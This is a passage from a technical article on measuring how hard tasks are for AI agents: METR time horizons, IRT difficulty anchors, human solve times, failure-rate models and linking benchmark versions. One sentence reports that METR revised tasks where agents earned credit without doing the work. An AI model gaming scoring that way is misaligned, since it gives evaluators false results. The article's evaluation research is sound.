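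The formula also gives horizons at other success rates. With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 12 minutes when h is 60. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Two agents with the same h can still perform very differently on shorter and longer tasks, because β can differ. If β were 1.2, an agent with a 60-minute horizon would pass 92% of 15-minute tasks and 8% of four-hour tasks. A developer should therefore report β or a second horizon as well as h.

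The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The same fit works for a model under restrictions, such as having to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The human times don't change, so horizons with and without the restriction are on the same scale. If a model's horizon were 60 minutes with written reasoning and four minutes without, the factor of 15 would show how much the model relies on writing. Measuring one checkpoint without written reasoning and the next with it would confuse this effect with progress.

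### How strong models outgrew the suite

In the original results, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). The horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) across the strongest models of those years.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Testers had timed only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in this release, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

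Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to locate a horizon, and by then it was running short of tasks that models couldn't solve. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

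When so few tasks determine the upper part of the curve, details of the analysis can noticeably change the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularization, which keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

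METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

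Timing people on longer tasks takes many hours of skilled work. If half of all attempts fail, as they did on the longer tasks in the original suite, getting five successful times for a 40-hour task takes about ten attempts and up to 400 hours. That is nearly a sixth of all the human hours in the original study. Estimating the times takes much less work, but the estimates may all be wrong in the same direction. If every estimated time above eight hours were twice the true time, the strongest models' horizons would be up to twice as long as they should be. Weaker models' horizons would hardly change, so progress would look faster than it was.

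### Tasks of equal length that are not equally hard

The time humans need for a task stays the same when the policy changes, and difficulty bands based on it don't produce false gains through regression to the mean. However, it is often a poor predictor of a model's results on individual tasks.

Human time predicts success rates well across the whole suite, but much less well among tasks of similar length. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over their models. But human times in the suite run from one second to 30 hours, and over so wide a range even a rough measure of difficulty will predict success well. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved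 another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With β = 0.6, the formula would give every one of these tasks a success rate between 44% and 59%.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly elsewhere on this logarithmic scale. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A developer who separated "easy" from "medium" tasks at ten minutes would be dividing tasks that are about equally hard for AI systems.

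Outside software engineering, the relation between human time and model success can be very different. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records from several programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the models tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for the earlier Opus 4.6. If β were 0.6, that horizon would imply a success rate of about 85% on a task of median length.

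Part of that gap comes from a limit of 500 steps and from strict scoring, since Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% when partial work counted. Human time still predicted difficulty to some extent, because completion fell towards zero on the longest tasks. But many tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents. The benchmark's developers attribute most failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping checks. Someone used to office work may handle all of these without much extra time.

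Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks in their suite on 16 signs of "messiness", such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so the rate at which the time horizon grows may apply more widely than its value in minutes.

### Whose hours they are

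METR's testers start each task with about as much context as a new employee or freelancer would have. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix them. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratios held for every task, a 60-minute horizon in contractor time would be 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time.

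Errors in the human times would affect the growth rate only if they varied with task length, because a constant factor would multiply every model's horizon equally. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from a similar period. The SWE-bench Verified times were annotators' estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were furthest below contractor times on the easiest tasks, which makes the horizons of weaker models too short and the later growth look too fast.

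Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is very small and that METR drew it from its researchers' peers. The sample size is a fair concern for individual labels, since the longer tasks in the original suite averaged only about three or four successful human runs each. Random errors in the labels partly cancel over a whole suite, although they also tend to flatten the fitted curve. An unrepresentative group of testers is a bigger problem for estimating what a model could do in an ordinary workplace than for comparing two checkpoints, because both checkpoints attempt the same tasks with the same labels.

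### How the horizon depends on the task mix

When METR replaced its 170-task suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human times for 26 others. It then re-estimated the horizons of several existing models.

| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks, minutes | Horizon on 228 tasks, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
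| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Although none of these models had changed, GPT-5's horizon went from 16 to 59 times GPT-4's, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a small part to new evaluation software. Each new estimate is within or close to the old one's uncertainty interval, but the intervals are wide. A developer who switched suites between two checkpoints could easily report a gain that came from the new tasks.

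OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the company's own research tasks by how long they would take a person, and its data show how much the kind of work matters.

| Estimated human time | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the human times are estimates. Fitting METR's formula to the two bands, with each band at its geometric midpoint, gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The first figure lies below the range of the data, so it is only a rough guide. Still, both horizons are far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 on its own suite in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such gaps as evidence that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and overstate what AI can do in real research.

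These bands have fixed limits, and an agent's success doesn't move a task from one to another. But the tasks inside them may still change, because a company's work changes over seven months. OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a band were split evenly between these two kinds of task, agents would succeed at 52% of it. If monitoring tasks fell to a fifth of the band, the same agents would succeed at only 36%. A band of human times shows progress reliably only if its tasks stay the same, or if each new sample has the same mix of work.

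The problem grows when the models are years apart. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes comparisons of horizons across model generations as contested for this reason.

### The dispute over a constant failure rate

METR's formula describes how success falls with task length but gives no reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

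S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that passes half of its one-hour tasks passes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps, all of which had to succeed.

With a 60-minute horizon, the two formulas agree at one hour and differ elsewhere.

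| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's formula, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 hours | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The difference matters most to someone who needs high reliability. The 99% horizon is 52 seconds if the failure rate is constant, but 18 seconds under METR's formula. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

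Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted the results of Kwa and colleagues about as well as theirs did, with one fewer parameter. His curve predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 (15 minutes divided by 59 minutes), which is fairly close given the noise. The curve did not fit the results of human testers. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

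Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. In January 2026, Hamilton found that the rate falls for both people and models. In February, Ord abandoned his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates fall during a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the fitted curves can't support that conclusion. Each point on a horizon curve comes from different tasks, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks give an agent a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half give it a half-life of four hours. Average success is then 73% on 15-minute tasks, 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. The first 15 minutes of length remove 27% of the successes, while another 15 minutes removes 7% of the remaining successes at one hour and 4% at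 four hours. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall steeply with length because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly of the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Zhao proves that a curve of METR's form is compatible with falling, constant and rising failure rates whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so even perfect measurements of the curve could not show which of the three is correct.

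Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent succeeds in two separate runs of a one-hour task exactly as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. This is true of each kind of task, so it is also true of the average:

P(two runs of length t both succeed) = S(2t)

In the example with two kinds of task, both sides are 36% when t is one hour. If the failure rate is higher in the second hour of a task than in the first, the left side is larger. If it is lower, the left side is smaller. The test assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of kinds as short ones.

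Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the 170-task release, the results suggested a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. Results for the 228-task release were less consistent. Zhao could compare separate batches for only five of its ten strongest models, and three of those showed a rising rate. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that people had timed, none of the ten showed a rising rate.

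A rising rate could mean that an agent's early mistakes cause later ones. It could also mean that longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't reflect, while the agent's performance stays the same as it works. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run an agent repeatedly on each version.

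## Choosing an anchor, checking it and replacing it

A reference policy, a reference population and human solve times all keep a task's difficulty fixed while the measured policy trains. These anchors differ in what a gain on "hard tasks" means and in the resources they require, and any of them can come to depend on the measured policy.

| | Reference policy | Reference population with IRT | Human solve time |
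|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Is the policy improving on tasks that one particular model finds hard? | Is it improving on tasks that a range of models find hard? | Is it improving on tasks that take people a long time? |
| Cost | 128 to 256 rollouts per task | Up to 384 rollouts per task, plus checks on the fit | Hours of skilled work per task |
| When it stops discriminating | The reference passes or fails nearly every rollout | All the models pass a task, or all fail it | The policy passes most of the longest tasks that people have timed |
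| How it could depend on the measured policy | The developer filters tasks by the policy's results, or reuses the rollouts that set the bands as the baseline | The policy or its relatives join the population, or the developer refits the scale at each checkpoint | The developer drops or re-times tasks after seeing the policy's results, or infers the times from models |

Sun and colleagues ran 12 models up to 32 times each on every task, or up to 384 rollouts per task. For 600 tasks, that is up to 230,400 rollouts, three times as many as one reference policy needs at 128 per task. Public leaderboard results can replace most of these rollouts if they cover the right tasks. Kwa and colleagues' testers spent an average of about 15 hours per task, although more than a third of the tasks take a person under a minute.

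For checkpoints of a single run, one reference policy is usually enough, because any fixed set of tasks allows a valid comparison. A population of reference policies is worth the extra work when the developer compares models from several families. Human completion times are most useful when the readers don't know the models.

Human completion times don't depend on any model, but models can still affect which tasks stay in the suite. METR revised or removed some tasks for its *Time Horizon 1.1* suite because agents could easily earn credit without doing the work. Such repairs are necessary, but if they are based only on faults found in the strongest model's rollouts, they will tend to lower that model's score more than the others'.

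Because human times contain errors, the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking testers' failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be wrong if stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't check.

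### How far human and model difficulty agree

Task difficulty estimated from model results agrees most closely with human time on METR's original 170 tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty by fitting a 2PL model to results from several benchmarks. On METR's tasks, a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the same line predicted the first human solvers' times less well (R² = 0.45), though 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

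The wide range of task lengths in METR's suite raises this correlation. If the line and the scatter around it stayed the same but the tasks had only a quarter of the spread in log time, the correlation would fall from 0.90 to about 0.46. A straight line can also fit well overall but miss a local departure, such as the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

Liu, Gala and colleagues also estimate that the length of task the best models can solve doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The two estimates share much of their evidence, although Liu, Gala and colleagues describe theirs as independent support for METR's trend. They used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours, and their data included METR's tasks.

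Agreement is much weaker on exam and competition questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the 1PL model to leaderboard results from over 4,000 models per dataset and compared the difficulties with features such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. *RIDE* (2025), a paper on a method for altering mathematics problems, used difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics community. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used difficulty values from tests on real students.

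| Questions | Human measure | Models | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 4,437 | 0.56 | Kordi and colleagues |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | 4,437 | −0.08 | Kordi and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 5,870 | 0.49 | Kordi and colleagues |
| 2,000 mathematics questions | Art of Problem Solving ratings | 35 | 0.34 | *RIDE* |
| SAT mathematics | Students' results | 21 | 0.39 | Li, Chen and colleagues |
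| Cambridge English reading | Students' results | 21 | 0.31 | Li, Chen and colleagues |
| US medical licensing exam | Students' results | 21 | 0.13 | Li, Chen and colleagues |

These correlations determine how much two sets of bands would overlap. Suppose both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve and the hardest third of tasks under each anchor counts as "hard". At a correlation of 0.90, about 80% of the tasks that are hard under one anchor are also hard under the other. The share falls to just under half at 0.34 and to 39% at 0.13, barely more than the 33% expected by chance.

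Some of the disagreement is less meaningful than it looks. Answer length and the number of steps are properties of a text, and people may not find questions with longer answers harder. Students' results are better evidence, but about three quarters of the medical questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models, and IRT can hardly rank questions that nearly every model passes. Even among the third of questions that students found hardest, 70% were this easy for the models. Results from a population of weaker models might agree more closely with students' results.

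The opposite case was rare in these exams. Of the third of questions that were easiest for students, no more than 1.3% in any exam were too hard for most of the models. Office work differs, since *OSWorld 2.0* includes many tasks that people find easy and agents do not. Model-derived difficulty also reflects more than a task's intellectual demands. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists feasibility, strictness of scoring and familiarity among the factors that an IRT difficulty may reflect. A simple task may therefore appear hard for every model in the population if its checker is unusually strict.

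The choice of anchor may affect whether training on easy tasks appears to help with hard ones. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal groups by IRT difficulty, trained on one group at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups and less as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. They suspect that earlier studies conflict partly because of human labels. But Hase and colleagues also used some model-based measures, and they divided easy from hard more coarsely, so the labels may not be the main cause.

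### Asking a language model how hard a task is

A developer without the budget for rollouts or human testers could ask a language model to rate each task's difficulty. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, tested this on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The official difficulty values (b) come from an IRT analysis of students' answers. Ten models rated the questions from 1 to 10, and Brant and colleagues converted the official values to the same scale, where one unit of b equals 1.5 points.

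With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between predicted and official difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The better models gave a usable signal about which questions were harder, but every model rated the exam too easy. OpenAI's o3 underestimated difficulty by about 3 points, or two units of b, and most of the others by about one point. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any of the models did (1.40 at best), but it would not have ranked the questions.

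Brant and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a constant to each model's ratings. This doesn't change the ranking of the tasks, so it would help a developer who uses fixed cutoffs but not one who divides the tasks into equal thirds. At a correlation of 0.37, only about half of the tasks guessed to be in the hardest third would belong there.

The constant must also suit the type of task. In *BRIDGE*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro overestimated how long people needed for the Cybench puzzles, the opposite of the error on the Brazilian exam. Finding the right correction requires some tasks of the same type with measured difficulties.

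Stronger models don't reliably estimate difficulty better. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, GPT-4.1's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with students' results, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5. The ratings were also a poor guide to the models' own mistakes. When a question that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such ratings are suitable for a first sorting of new tasks before anyone measures their difficulty. If the sorting is used across several checkpoints, the same frozen model has to produce all the ratings.

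### Replacing an anchor that has become too easy

A successful policy will eventually pass nearly everything in the hard band. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated when the three strongest models from the previous half-year all answer it correctly. Because this rule uses earlier models, the newest models' results don't affect which questions they face.

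If a developer replaced the whole set, nothing would connect the new results to the old. The new set should therefore keep some of the old tasks as common items. Suppose the developer calibrates it on a stronger population, which gives the new scale a different zero and unit. Every common item has a difficulty on both scales, and a straight line converts one to the other:

b_old = A · b_new + B

Say the common items have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the new one. Matching the standard deviations gives A, and matching the means then gives B:

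A = 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25

B = 0.5 − 1.25 × (−0.5) = 1.125

A new task with a difficulty of 1.6 on the new scale has a difficulty of 3.125 on the old one. The same formula converts abilities, but discriminations have to be divided by A to keep the predicted pass rates unchanged. In a 1PL model that sets every discrimination to 1, stretching the scale would change the predictions, so only B can be adjusted. A ratio of 1.25 would then be a sign that the model doesn't fit both calibrations.

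This method, called mean–sigma linking, also works with shared solvers. Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated ATLAS's questions in separate subsets of at least 100, then aligned the subsets using the models, all of which had answered every question. A developer can likewise run some of the old reference models on the new tasks.

Some common items will fit the line badly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links a benchmark's language versions using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks vary least between languages. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for the Duolingo English Test, whose question bank changes constantly. They fit a provisional line, remove the tenth of common items furthest from it and fit the line again, up to five times. They then use a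 more robust method to make the final link. Question difficulties from four quarterly calibrations, linked and combined, correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. That test had hundreds of thousands of test-takers per quarter, far more than any population of language models.

Human solve times need no such conversion, since an hour is the same length in both sets, but a time horizon still depends on the mix of tasks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven models on METR's old and new suites. When new horizons were plotted against old ones on logarithmic scales, the slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. That slope alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 that METR reported after the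 change. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models.

METR kept 155 of its 170 original tasks but changed the definition or human time of 53 of those, leaving 102 unchanged. Results on those 102 tasks would give the cleanest comparison between models tested on different suites. A developer who replaces a reference policy can make a similar comparison by running both references on the common tasks and running at least one old checkpoint on the new set.

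Linking gives wrong results if models have trained on the common items. Suppose the models in the new population have seen the answers, which lowers the difficulty of every common item on the new scale by 0.6. Their mean difficulty is then −1.1 instead of −0.5, and B is 1.875 instead of 1.125. This overstates the difficulty of every new task, and the ability of every checkpoint measured on the new tasks, by 0.75 units.

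Removing the worst-fitting items can't correct this, because all the common items have moved together and still lie on a straight line. The procedure would probably find the leaked items if there were only a few, but if most had leaked, it might remove the clean ones instead. A reference model frozen before the leak provides a better check. If its ability was 1.0 on the old scale, its results on the new tasks should convert back to about 1.0, but with the faulty link they convert to 1.75. Keeping the common items private makes a leak less likely.

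### One complete evaluation of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to compare three training methods that start from the same model, with five saved checkpoints for each.

1. **Hold out the tasks.** The developer sets aside 600 tasks and searches all the training data for copies of them. Evidence supports this step, since Duan found most of one collection of test problems in a public training set.

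2. **Freeze the bands.** A fixed model from outside the comparison attempts each task 128 times. The developer sorts the tasks into three bands of 200 by its pass rates, then saves the lists with the prompt, checker and rollout budget. The need for frozen bands follows from reasoning alone, but the turnover in the GSM8K run is evidence that the problem is large in practice.

3. **Measure the baseline with fresh rollouts.** The starting model attempts every task 32 times, and none of these rollouts affects the bands. A second set of the same size serves as a null test. The evidence here is strong: an apparent loss almost vanished when Zhang and Long separated selection from scoring.

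4. **Use the same bands for every method.** All 15 checkpoints attempt the same tasks 32 times each, under the same conditions. With 200 tasks in a band, luck in the rollouts gives each gain a standard error of at most 0.9 points. This step rests on reasoning: if each method had its own bands, a difference between methods could come from the tasks.

5. **Check the result with a second anchor.** The developer sorts the same tasks by population difficulty or human time and recalculates the gains, which requires no new rollouts from the checkpoints. If the gain on hard tasks appears under only one anchor, the report should name that anchor in the claim. There is good evidence that anchors disagree, but only reasoning supports the idea that a gain under two anchors is more likely to hold under a third.

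6. **Report transitions beside the means.** For this table, the developer sorts each task by the policy's own pass rate at the baseline and again at the final checkpoint, then counts the moves between bands. The null test shows how many moves to expect from noise. Evidence supports the step, because Kim and colleagues' transition table showed which questions had produced the rise in average accuracy.

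7. **Leave current-policy difficulty in the task sampler.** The system keeps choosing training tasks by the policy's latest pass rates, and those values play no part in the reported bands. Evidence favours fresh values for this job, since Bae and colleagues' filter worked better with current pass rates than with old ones.

The anchor requires 76,800 rollouts from the reference policy, compared with 326,400 for the 15 checkpoints, the baseline and the null test combined. A later run can reuse the bands without repeating the reference rollouts, as long as its training data doesn't contain the tasks.
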